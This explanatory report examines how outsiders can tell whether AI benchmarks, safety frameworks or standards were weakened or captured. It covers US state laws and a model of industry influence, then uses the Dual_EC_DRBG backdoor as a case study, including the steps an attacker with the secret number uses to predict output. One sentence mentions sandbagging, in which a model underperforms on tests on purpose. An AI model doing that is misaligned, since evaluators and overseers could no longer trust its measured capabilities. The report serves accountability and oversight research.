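# How outsiders can tell whether an AI safety test or standard was made easy to pass

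## What it means to weaken a safety test, and what outsiders can see

AI developers test their systems to learn what the systems can do and whether they are safe enough to release. Regulators, customers and the public then rely on the results. But the people who choose the questions, decide how to score the answers and set the passing result may work for the company whose system is being tested, or take its money. If the test is too easy, a dangerous system can score well. Most of the people who would suffer from such a mistake are outsiders, meaning that they have no privileged access to the drafting of the test, its hidden questions or the developer's records.

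A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI systems. Humanity's Last Exam is a current example. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes its creators as saying that high accuracy on it would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers. A *pass mark* is the score or finding at which a system counts as acceptable. For example, if a developer releases a new model because it has found its safeguards for that model adequate, that finding is the pass mark.

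A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set one at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. That document is a *safety framework*, a developer's own published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for. A *standard* comes from a recognised body and specifies what developers must do or test, and how. One such standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026 to support the European Union's AI Act, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research briefing from that month.

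### What depends on the result

Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, and buyers use them to choose between models. Operators and regulators use them to judge whether a system is ready for use, and journalists use them to report on AI's progress. The law also increasingly relies on them.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) found that several provisions of the EU's AI Act rely on benchmarks. Providers of "high-risk" systems will need them to show accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and regulators will need them to decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. The Act also presumes that a system meets a legal requirement if it conforms to the matching harmonised standard (one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal). A lax standard would therefore make the law easier to satisfy, even if the Act itself stayed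 the same.

Standards bodies also affect when rules take effect. The two European bodies writing the standards for high-risk AI missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly for that reason, according to European Parliament Research. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to a Code of Practice, but following it does not give them a presumption of compliance.

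California took a different approach with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies check that evidence. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their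 results with each new model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final form of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). New York's *Transparency requirements* (2026) repeat California's duties almost word for word, except that the developer must describe its approach "in detail". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the violations as failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework.

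That list doesn't include setting the threshold in the wrong place. A developer seems to avoid liability if it describes an undemanding framework honestly and in enough detail, then follows it, but a developer with a demanding framework runs a legal risk every time it falls short. This gives companies a reason to promise less, so outsiders have reason to examine what a framework requires as well as whether the company follows it.

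### Where a test can become easier

Test designers make at least five choices, each of which can make a test easier to pass. They choose what the test covers, which questions to include, how to word and format them, how to score the answers, and where to set the pass mark. A test of chemical knowledge doesn't protect against biological misuse, however strict it is. Coverage can be thin without anyone intending it. Eriksson and colleagues, for example, cite research that found practically no benchmarks for corrigibility, which is a system's readiness to accept correction. Small differences in wording or formatting can also shift results a good deal.

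The last choice is who may run the test, and on which version of the system. In California, section 22757.12 requires a developer to state how far outside evaluators took part, but sets no minimum. A company that does its own testing can choose which version to test. In an interview remark cited by Branford and Kraft, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's team had used different models for different benchmarks when it presented its Llama 4 family in 2025. This made the reported results less meaningful, even though the benchmarks hadn't changed.

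A test for dangerous capabilities can be made easier to pass by making its questions harder. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy Benchmark measures knowledge that could help someone build such weapons, so a high score is alarming. A developer that hopes to stay below a capability threshold therefore benefits from a test on which its model scores poorly.

This invented example illustrates the effect of question choice. A system gives safe answers to 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. The test has 100 items, and the pass mark is 90%.

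| Easy items | Hard items | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.60 × 98 + 0.40 × 60 | 82.8% | Fail |
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 × 98 + 0.10 × 60 | 94.2% | Pass |

The system is the same in both rows, and it still fails four in ten hard items. Each hard item replaced by an easy one adds 0.38 points, a hundredth of the gap between 98 and 60. Nineteen swaps, which leave 79 easy items and 21 hard ones, are enough for the system to pass. None of the new questions has to be wrong or silly, and a reader checking them one at a time might find nothing to object to.

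### Four explanations for an easy test

Suppose an outsider discovers that the test in use has the 90–10 mix. Several histories could lie behind it.

Someone may have deliberately weakened the test by picking a mix of questions that makes it protect less than it appears to. The best documented case of deliberate weakening in a technical standard is Dual_EC_DRBG, from cryptography. Another possible explanation is capture, in which the companies whose systems face the test controlled it or strongly influenced it. Capture does not require bad faith, since engineers on a drafting committee may propose the kind of question they know, and their own system will tend to do well on it. The two explanations can overlap, but either can occur without the other. A government agency might sabotage a standard that it will never have to pass, and a test written by the industry can still be hard.

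The third candidate is honest error, which is common. Branford and Kraft report a review of 445 benchmarks for language models in which more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition. A little under half gave no justification or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Eriksson and colleagues describe an older, innocent failure from medicine, in which a system seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy but was detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance dropped by over 20%. Because design flaws are so common, a badly designed test is weak evidence that someone weakened it on purpose.

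Finally, the test may have been demanding when it was new. A test is saturated when nearly all current systems pass it, so it no longer separates them. Systems reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, less than eighteen months after its release. In the invented test, thirty of today's "easy" items might have been hard two years ago, in which case nobody swapped any items.

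The public loses the same protection whichever explanation is true, but the remedies differ. New questions fix saturation but do little about capture if the same people write them. The explanations are hard to tell apart, and Branford and Kraft think widespread intentional misconduct may be impossible to prove. Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, is a different problem because the test may be sound while the model's answers are misleading.

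### A model of capture

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the self-interest of the companies under test into an equation. Think of a benchmark as a list of items, and let ω_j be the weight of item j, which fixes how much the item counts. A firm, labelled i, can spend effort on shaping the design. The weights then become

ω_j = ω_j^0 + λ ℓ_i a_ij

The first term on the right, ω_j^0, is the weight that item j would have had without the firm's influence. ℓ_i is the effort the firm puts into influence, such as grants or staff time on committees. The term a_ij indicates whether item j favours the firm's particular strengths. In the simplest reading, it is 1 if so and 0 if not. λ is zero or more and measures how easily the firm can influence the design process. If λ is zero, the firm's effort doesn't change the weights.

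A producer who wants to make a system look good seldom needs to change the weights openly, because the producer can choose which questions to include. The same equation describes this choice if each weight is either 1 (the question is in) or 0 (it is out). Influence then changes a 0 to a 1 for a question that suits the firm. Esposito and Zhang suspect that this is the more common form of capture. They define it broadly to include which subjects the test emphasizes, which kinds of failure it omits and when the producer retires a question.

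To see why the incentive grows with the stakes, take the firm's payoff, which they write as

Π_i = R(s_i) − C(e_q,i, e_b,i) − κ(ℓ_i)

Here R(s_i) is the reward the firm gets for its score s_i, C is what it spends on improving the system (e_q,i) and tuning it to this particular benchmark (e_b,i), and κ(ℓ_i) is the cost of its influence. To maximize its payoff, the firm adds influence until the cost of a little more equals the resulting gain in score times the reward per extra point. If market access, regulation or reputation comes to depend on the score, each point is worth more and the firm has reason to push harder. A larger λ also gives it reason to, because the same effort moves the weights further. With a pass mark, the reward for an extra point can be much larger just below the mark. For the invented system, moving from 83% to 89% may be worth very little, while moving from 89% to 90%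 may be worth a product launch.

In the paper's equations, the weights determine how well the benchmark separates good systems from bad, but nothing links them directly to a firm's score. The natural way to add that link is to treat the score as a weighted average of the results on the items. Extra weight on the favoured items then raises the score whenever the firm does better on them than on the test as a whole. The invented system meets this condition on easy items, where it scores 98%, compared with 82.8% on the whole test. With this link added, the paper's conclusion holds, but it is only about incentives. Esposito and Zhang did not measure how often firms try to influence benchmarks or how often they succeed.

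*The Benchmark Ceiling* is itself connected to micro1, a company that recruits experts and supplies them for AI training and evaluation. The paper's data on more than 1,000 credentialed professionals come from micro1, and *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists Esposito as the company's chief economist. *The Benchmark Ceiling* also recommends more investment in expert evaluators, which is good for micro1's business. The capture equation does not use the company's data and can be judged on its logic, but the findings on how scarce and well paid such experts are call for more caution.

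### What an outsider can see

An outsider could find that connection in a few minutes because author pages are public. The text of a standard or framework, the headline scores, the authors' names and employers, any funding statement and the sequence of published versions are normally public too. For example, the author notes in *Trust but Verify* disclose that, after their work on the report, one of the thirteen writers joined Anthropic, another moved to the California office that receives companies' risk summaries, and an adviser went to OpenAI. A careful reader might look into these moves, but they are not evidence that anyone slanted the text.

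Changes to safety frameworks are becoming easier to track, at least for the largest developers. SB 53 requires these developers to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so anyone who kept the old text can compare the two versions.

Outsiders rarely see discarded drafts, rejected questions or test runs that the developer chose not to report. Questions still in use are often kept secret with good reason, because developers could train on them if they were published, and Esposito and Zhang themselves favour protecting them. Other gaps are harder to justify. Eriksson and colleagues found that it is often difficult to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark's data was created, and they cite a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four supplied the scripts needed to replicate the results. An outsider who sees only a score of 94.2% cannot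 tell which of the two invented tests produced it. Separate results for easy and hard items would let anyone work out the score under a different mix.

The new laws also leave some of this hidden. Developers in California and New York may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. For models that a company uses only internally, California receives summaries of the risk assessments and keeps them confidential, according to an analysis by the state legislature.

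## Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard weakened on purpose

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards for the civilian side of the federal government, published it in June 2006 and dropped it in 2014. The design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes. Whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret number that makes all its output predictable, and press reports on leaked NSA memos later indicated that the agency had engineered this weakness. Enough internal papers have since become public to compare, date by date, what outsiders could work out with what insiders already knew.

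### What a random number generator does

Computers use random numbers as secret keys, which nobody should be able to guess, and as *nonces*, public numbers that a program uses only once. The hardware supplies a little physical randomness, and a *pseudorandom number generator* uses it to calculate as many numbers as the software needs. The calculation adds no randomness, so anyone who learns the generator's internal state (the number it is currently working from) can repeat the calculation and get every later number.

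In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) write that the most important design goal of a cryptographic random-number generator is that nobody can predict its outputs from other outputs. For example, when a browser connects to a server using TLS, the protocol behind https addresses, the server sends a random number, called a nonce, unencrypted. It then draws another number from the same generator and uses it to work out the secret encryption key. An eavesdropper who can compute the second number from the first can read the whole session without attacking the cipher.

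### The two constants and the key

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can find sP quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a feasible way to find s from P and sP.

The standard lists two fixed points, P and Q. If x(A) means the x-coordinate of a point A, then each request for a random number sets off two calculations:

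s → x(sP)

output = x(sQ)

The generator multiplies P by its current state s, and the x-coordinate of the result becomes its new state. It then multiplies Q by the new state and takes the x-coordinate of that result. On the curve that most published analysis covers, this second x-coordinate is a 256-bit number. The generator drops the top 16 bits and outputs the other 240, or 30 bytes. To produce more output, the generator repeats these steps.

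Neither calculation can feasibly be reversed, so the output should reveal nothing about the state. But someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ and sees one full output can attack the generator as follows.

1. The 16 missing bits have 65,536 possible values, and the attacker tries them all. Only about half give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,768 candidates for sQ. (Each x-coordinate belongs to two points, but both lead to the same answer.)
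2. The attacker multiplies each candidate by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
3. The x-coordinate of sP is, by the update rule, the generator's next state.
4. The attacker runs the generator forward from each candidate state and compares the result with the next output. The candidate that matches predicts everything that follows.

To illustrate the second step with ordinary numbers, let Q be 5 and d be 3, so that P = d × Q = 15, and let the state be 7. The attacker sees 7 × 5 = 35 and multiplies it by 3 to get 105, which is also 7 × 15, the state times P. Anyone could find d here by dividing 15 by 5, but division is impractical on the curve, so only someone who built d in knows it.

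A designer can easily build in the back door by picking d and publishing P = dQ, or by starting from a fixed P, picking a secret number e, publishing Q = eP and calculating d from e, as *The basic back door*, a 2014 web page, explains. The number of points on the curve is prime, so a suitable d exists for every possible pair of points, whether or not anyone knows it. Nobody can tell from the points alone whether someone has d, because a Q made from a secret e looks just like a Q picked at random. Even an honest designer who made Q this way and then destroyed e couldn't prove that e was gone. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing the points with a public rule that leaves no room for a secret, such as deriving Q from the hash of a published string.

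### Through ANSI and ISO

The standard that first contained Dual EC came from a banking-security group under the non-profit American National Standards Institute (ANSI). John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined the work in 2003, described its history in a December 2013 set of slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. By his account, the work started around 1998, made little progress early on, and later became mainly a US government effort. He also said the group's documents were not available to the public.

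In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) consider this route a clever move by NSA. Academic cryptographers do much of the checking of NIST's proposals, but ANSI membership is too expensive for nearly all universities. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits only national standards bodies.

In 2003, ISO already had a well-advanced draft that did not include Dual EC. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted approved it, and most of the 150 or so comments asked for small corrections. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It offered a 153-page replacement drawn from the unfinished ANSI text, which included Dual EC and the same points P and Q that NIST would later publish. ISO's 2005 standard included the generator. Bernstein and colleagues describe this as a takeover. It might instead have been ordinary lobbying by a country that preferred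 its own draft, and the US comment is not enough to tell which. The points were in an international standard before any outside cryptographer had published an analysis of them.

In the summer of 2004, NIST obtained special permission from ANSI to post the June draft publicly ahead of a July workshop, then took it down afterwards. Several NSA employees participated actively in the workshop, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. By published estimates, the generator was between a hundred and thousands of times slower than its rivals. In his slides, Johnson justified this by claiming "increased assurance", on the idea that the generator's security rested on a hard problem in number theory. Bernstein and colleagues know of no document published at the time that named NSA as the source. When NIST issued its own version, Special Publication 800-90, it listed Kelsey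 and his NIST colleague Elaine Barker as the authors.

### Kelsey asks where Q came from

On 27 October 2004 Kelsey sent Johnson an email with the subject "Minding our Ps and Qs in Dual_EC", asking where Q came from. Johnson replied 25 minutes later that P was the curve's usual starting point and Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". That private key is the e of the construction above, so anyone who kept it would have the back door. Johnson added that Q could also be generated in the open way used for standard points, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

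This email is probably the strongest evidence against an innocent explanation to have come out of NIST's files. It is hard to see why an agency would forbid a committee member to discuss safer points, even if it had practical reasons to keep its existing ones, and Bernstein and colleagues can't think of a legitimate reason either. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't recognized the email's significance at the time. He also knew that he didn't understand the mathematics well enough. In an internal draft of the section on choosing a generator, he wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" a page after asking Johnson or "one of the NSA guys" to look over his text.

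Others discovered the back door within months. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom, who took part in the ANSI discussions, filed a provisional patent application in January 2005. It described the back door, ways of using it (for example, to give law enforcement access to encrypted traffic) and ways of closing it. That spring, the US patent office passed the application to the Department of Defense to check whether it should stay secret. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that NSA knew of the back door by April 2005. Kelsey says that Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft cryptographer, reported the same attack to the ANSI group in 2005.

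### An option that nobody used

Kelsey later said that NSA told the group it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to be able to get certified. By his account, NSA thought it was reasonable to let other users generate their own.

NIST would have done better to generate a fresh Q by a public method and recommend that, while still permitting NSA's. In his slides, Kelsey calls verifiably random points the "obvious choice", but explains that the threat didn't seem real and that at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. So the group kept those points as the default and added an appendix on generating others.

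Two clauses in the NIST standard made that appendix nearly worthless. One advised users to keep to the supplied points "to avoid using potentially weak points". The other required the supplied points in "applications requiring certification" under FIPS 140-2, the federal requirements that a vendor's cryptographic products have to meet before many parts of the US government can buy them. NIST's instructions to testing laboratories also covered only those points. A company that made its own points as a precaution would therefore have lost its certificate.

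The certification clause was already in the June 2004 draft, and nobody changed it when the group added the section on alternative points, so clumsy editing is a possible explanation. The effect on users was the same either way, and Kelsey wrote in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever generated alternative points.

### Two papers on bias, and a revision

NIST published its draft on 16 December 2005 and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that the output was biased. Somebody watching the generator could predict bits with an edge of about 0.1% over guessing. That edge is small for practical purposes, but it is disqualifying for a generator whose selling point was assurance. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of the Technische Universiteit Eindhoven improved the attack in May and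 called the generator insecure.

The obvious repair was to discard many more bits of each output. This would also have closed the back door, which nobody had publicly announced yet, because an attacker can try every value of 16 missing bits but not of, say, 128. NIST standardised Dual EC in June 2006 without the change. Gjøsteen had missed the deadline for comments, but NIST considered late comments from two other people, including Johnson, and its staff were still editing the document in May.

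In March 2007 NIST revised the standard, and this time the change helped an attacker. The generator lets software mix in extra input, such as the time of day, with each request. The 2006 version mixed this input into the state s just before multiplying by P. An attacker who had recovered sQ could still compute sP, but the generator used a different multiple of P, and there was no known way to compute that multiple from sP, even for someone who knew the extra input. The 2007 version updated the state once more at the end of each request, before the next input was mixed in. An attacker could recover this updated state and then had only to guess the input.

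The official reason for the revision was that someone who stole the current state should not be able to work out the number the generator had just produced. This concern is real but minor, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that the designers could have met it more simply, and without helping the attacker, by absorbing the next input straight after the output and then updating. The revision is still weaker evidence than it first seems, because none of the attacks researchers later carried out on real software depended on the difference between the two versions.

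### What outsiders proved in 2007

Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow went public in August 2007, in a short informal talk at Crypto, an annual cryptography conference in Santa Barbara. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* relies only on the published standard, which gives Q as a constant without stating how it was derived. A number linking P and Q must exist, and in their experiments someone who knew it could predict all later output after seeing 32 bytes. They wrote on a slide that they were not accusing NIST of intentionally putting in a back door.

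In November, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the matter to a wider audience with *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007), which told readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. He did not know who, if anyone, had the secret numbers. It could have been NSA, one of its employees, or someone at NIST. He also gave a fair argument against the idea that the back door was deliberate. It made no sense as a trap because it was public and obvious, and the generator was too slow for anyone to choose willingly.

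NIST kept the algorithm and told Schneier in a letter that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'". Kostyuk and Landau point out that NIST should have asked whether someone could corrupt the algorithm, not whether someone had. Evidence that a person holds d would not normally turn up, because using the back door doesn't change the generator's behaviour.

### The leaks and the contract

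Most cryptographers then assumed that Dual EC was dead. On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. The documents described a programme costing $250 million a year, part of which aimed to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The *Times* also reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007. According to the *Times*, NSA wrote the standard, pushed it on ISO and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse".

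This is the main evidence of intent, but the published documents describe a general programme of influencing standards, and the link to Dual EC depends on memos that the *Times* quoted but did not release. Still, the newspaper's description fits only Dual EC, and it agrees with Johnson's email, which came out later and from a different source.

After the reports, people also rechecked NIST's list of validated products and found Dual EC in dozens of commercial software libraries. It was the default in one of them, RSA's BSAFE. Menn (2013) offered a reason in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*. Two sources familiar with the contract told Reuters that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred generator. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. A longer version of the Reuters story, reposted by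 Artepolitica, adds that RSA adopted the algorithm before NIST approved it, and that NSA then cited the algorithm's early use inside the government to win NIST's approval.

The contract largely answers Schneier's objection. Few engineers would choose a slow and suspicious generator themselves, but a backdoor in one can still be effective if a popular product uses it by default.

### The test on real software

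Knowing d might still have been useless in practice, because real programs reveal only some of their random output and use it in different ways. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) tested this in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. Because they didn't have the original d, they made new points with their own d, put them into four TLS libraries in place of the standard ones, and tried to recover the secrets of encrypted connections. For three of the libraries, they first had to reverse-engineer the compiled software to find the constants.

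These were the longest times the attack needed on a small cluster of 16 processors:

| Library and situation | What the attacker had to guess | Longest time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 16 missing bits | 0.04 |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 32 missing bits | 63.96 |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections seen | 32 missing bits | 62.97 |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection seen | about 34 bits in all | 182.64 |
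| OpenSSL, repaired, extra input known | 16 missing bits | 0.02 |
| OpenSSL, repaired, exact microsecond unknown | up to a million clock values as well | 83.32 |

The attack on BSAFE for C took under three seconds. The library kept unused random bytes for the next request, so two consecutive public values from the server together formed a full 30-byte output. The attack on Microsoft's library took about three hours in the hardest single-connection case. OpenSSL also mixes in a counter and a process number, and each additional unknown bit doubled the time. The attack also works on a recorded connection, for as long as someone keeps the recording.

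Some libraries were more exposed than others. Dual EC was optional in Microsoft's library, and it had never worked in OpenSSL, where a bug stopped the certified version from running with it. The researchers fixed the bug before testing and think some users may have quietly done the same. OpenSSL's library had passed certification with a generator that couldn't run, which suggests that the certificate was weak evidence that the certified code worked.

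RSA's Java library also contained disabled code for a TLS extension called Extended Random. An NSA employee and a contractor had proposed the extension in 2008, but the internet's standards body never adopted it. It makes each side send more public random data, which is harmless in itself but would speed up an attack on Dual EC by a factor of up to 65,000. The stated justification was that the public values should be twice as long as the security level, but Bernstein and colleagues find no known attack that would make this necessary. Some years later, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, that off-the-shelf Canon printers had the extension switched on. Green counts this as evidence of a concerted effort, but warns that with back doors "you never really get absolute proof", since an innocent explanation can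 always be made to fit.

The experiment showed that someone who knew d could read real traffic. It could not show whether anyone knew the original d, and Checkoway and colleagues say outright that they assessed the impact of a back door, not the probability that somebody had planted one.

### What RSA, NIST and NSA replied

RSA "categorically" denied that it had entered a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into its products. It said it had chosen Dual EC as the default in 2004, when NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had relied on NIST after 2007 to judge the concerns. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, criticises this defence. The denial depends on the word "known", and RSA did not dispute the payment. RSA probably was unaware of the flaw in 2004. But its reliance on NIST explains only why it kept Dual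 EC as an option, not why it kept it as the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, because NIST never recommended any of its four generators as a default.

RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, gave a commercial reason for the default in February 2014. He said the company's encryption customers were increasingly the federal government and its suppliers, and the default helped RSA meet certification requirements. Several of the current and former employees whom Menn interviewed said that government officials had misled the company about the formula, which RSA was well paid to distribute.

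NIST replied five days after the first reports, stating in its *Cryptographic Standards Statement* that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard" and that its process was transparent and public. It advised everyone to stop using Dual EC, reopened the standard for comment, removed the generator from a draft revision on 21 April 2014 and made the removal final in June 2015. None of the published papers contradicts NIST's statement about its intentions, but they show that its staff depended on NSA for the mathematics. Kelsey later acknowledged in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that participants had identified both the bias and the possible back door while the standard was still being drafted.

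Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA directorate responsible for protecting information, gave the agency's fullest defence in a talk in May 2014. He said the agency had only wanted a standard that covered its own equipment. He had told the standards group that nobody else would use the generator, "because it looks ugly, it's really slow", and that others could put in any parameters they wanted. The certification rule contradicts his claim about parameters, and the reported $10 million is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody else would use the generator. George also said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and show that the attack worked in real life, and that no one had, but Checkoway and colleagues had posted that demonstration the month before.

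Michael Wertheimer, NSA's director of research, went a little further in a published letter in early 2015. He called it "regrettable" that the agency had kept supporting Dual EC after researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor. Green pointed out that this regret covers only what NSA did after the discovery, not the original design. Wertheimer also wrote that implementers had to use NSA's points only for certain defence applications. Green objected that the full procedure for making other points was in an ANSI document that users had to buy. By mid-2015 Bernstein and colleagues had found no public comment from NSA on the certification rule, the payment to RSA or the instruction to Johnson to keep quiet.

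### What the public could know, and when

Much of the inside story came out through two requests under the US Freedom of Information Act, one from Matthew Stoller and Representative Alan Grayson, and the other from Andrew Crocker and Nate Cardozo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The rest came from leaks, a journalist's reporting and people who had been involved.

| Date | What the public could know | What came out later, and how |
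|---|---|---|
| 2003 | ISO was working on a standard for random number generators | The US demand that ISO replace its draft (from a change history that the cryptographer Bart Preneel gave to researchers) |
| June–July 2004 | The design and its points, in a draft that was online for a short time; workshop slides that named no designer | NSA as the source of the points (Kelsey's slides, 2013); the RSA contract (Reuters' sources, 2013) |
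| October 2004 | Nothing new | Johnson's email about Q (published in 2014) |
| 2005 | ISO's standard, for a fee; NIST's draft in December | Ferguson's warning to the ANSI group and NSA's answer (Kelsey's slides, 2014) |
| March–July 2006 | The two papers on bias; NIST's final text with its certification rule; Certicom's patent application, which explained the back door but went almost unnoticed until 2013 | NIST's use of other late comments (emails that the journalist Jeff Larson obtained in January 2014) |
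| 2007 | The March revision; Shumow and Ferguson's talk; Schneier's article | A copy of NIST's letter to Schneier (freedom-of-information files) |
| September–December 2013 | Press reports on the Snowden documents and the RSA contract | Kelsey's drafting notes (freedom-of-information files) |
| April 2014 | The test on real software; NIST's removal of Dual EC from its draft revision | |

By August 2007, outsiders had everything they needed to reject the generator, as the middle column shows. From the published text, they could prove that whoever made the points might hold a key to all the output. They could also see that the text gave no origin for Q and that certified products had to use Q. Evidence that NSA had intended this emerged only six years later, through a leak. The number d has never become public.

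## Checking how constants, seeds and samples were chosen

Cryptographers can avoid suspicion like that surrounding Dual EC's point Q by generating constants with a public rule that anyone can rerun. AI tests involve similar choices, such as which questions to sample, how to word the instructions and which model to use for grading. A public rule helps with these too, but only partly, because the designer may have picked the rule.

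### Constants that anyone can recompute

A *nothing-up-my-sleeve number* is a constant that a designer derives from a simple public rule to show that nobody picked it for a hidden purpose. The cipher Blowfish starts from the fractional part of π. SHA-256, a hash function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, starts from the fractional parts of the square roots of the first eight primes. Its first starting value, 6a09e667, is the beginning of the fractional part of √2 (0.41421356…) written in base 16.

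These constants only need to lack an obvious pattern, and the digits of π do. Using π also leaves a designer little choice, as long as the digits are taken from the beginning. If a designer started at the four-millionth digit, users would be right to wonder how many other starting points the designer had tried.

A number that looks random gives no such assurance, because a harmful constant can look random too. The seeds behind NIST's elliptic curves, for instance, went unexplained from 2000 until October 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced them to a computer's clock. Hashing a seed stops a designer from choosing the resulting curve directly, but the designer can still try one seed after another.

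Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, measured how much computing such a search takes. They looked for a curve with a harmless marker that stood in for a secret weakness and occurs in only about one curve in four billion. With 41 graphics cards, they found one within seven hours.

### How many other choices would have passed?

Cryptographers often call this the BADA55 paper, after the marker it uses. Its more surprising result is about constants that do come with an explanation. A designer who derives a curve from π or e still has to settle many details, and most have several reasonable-sounding options. Because these options multiply, a few small decisions can produce a huge number of complete procedures.

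Brainpool, a German consortium, published a procedure for generating curves that starts from the constant e. Bernstein and colleagues identified millions of natural-sounding variations on it and ran about a million of them. Any one curve had about a 1 in 131,000 chance of containing the letters BADA55 in the right place, and quite a few did. They published two of these, which start from different constants, partly to show that they had chosen the letters in advance. The revised 2015 paper also covers a simpler approach from Microsoft researchers, which takes the smallest numbers that meet stated criteria. That approach had 294,912 defensible versions.

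The number of different choices that the public would also have accepted is the *design freedom*. To turn it into a probability, let N be that number and let ε be the fraction of acceptable choices that have the hidden flaw. If the flaws are scattered at random, one choice is sound with probability 1 − ε, and all N are sound with probability (1 − ε)^N. The chance that a designer can find at least one flawed choice is therefore

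1 − (1 − ε)^N

If a flaw affects one choice in a million, a designer who could choose only among the paper's 17 natural constants would have about a 0.002% chance of finding a flawed one. With a million acceptable choices, the chance is about 63%. The table applies the formula to the paper's other counts.

| How the designer justifies the choice | Acceptable choices (N) | Chance that at least one has a one-in-a-million flaw |
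|---|---|---|
| A constant from a list of 17, with everything else fixed | 17 | 0.002% |
| The fastest curve that meets stated security criteria | fewer than 960 | under 0.1% |
| The smallest numbers that meet stated criteria | 294,912 | 26% |
| A hash of a well-known constant | about 1 million | 63% |

For a flaw that affects one choice in a hundred thousand, the figure in the third row rises to 95%.

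These values of N are judgements that Bernstein and colleagues extrapolated from constants earlier designers had used without complaint, not results from a survey of which rules cryptographers would accept. A sceptic could reject many of their options, but would have to cut the last row to about 10,000 choices before the chance fell to 1%. The "fastest curve" row needs extra scrutiny because the best-known curve of that type, Curve25519, is Bernstein's own design, though he and his colleagues say they counted generously for the attacker there. They know of no proposal that leaves only one possible curve, and they don't claim that anyone has sabotaged a real standard in this way.

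They also reran Brainpool's published procedure and found that it produced none of Brainpool's standard curves below 512 bits. A few years later, another document published a procedure that does produce them. The two procedures differ only in the details of the search, so this looks like a slip. But the researchers found no public mention of it, and a published procedure protects people only if someone checks it.

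An outsider should ask whether the designer explained the choice of constant, seed or sample, and also how many other choices the public would have accepted. If the designer could have explained a million other choices equally well, a good explanation for this one is weak evidence of honesty.

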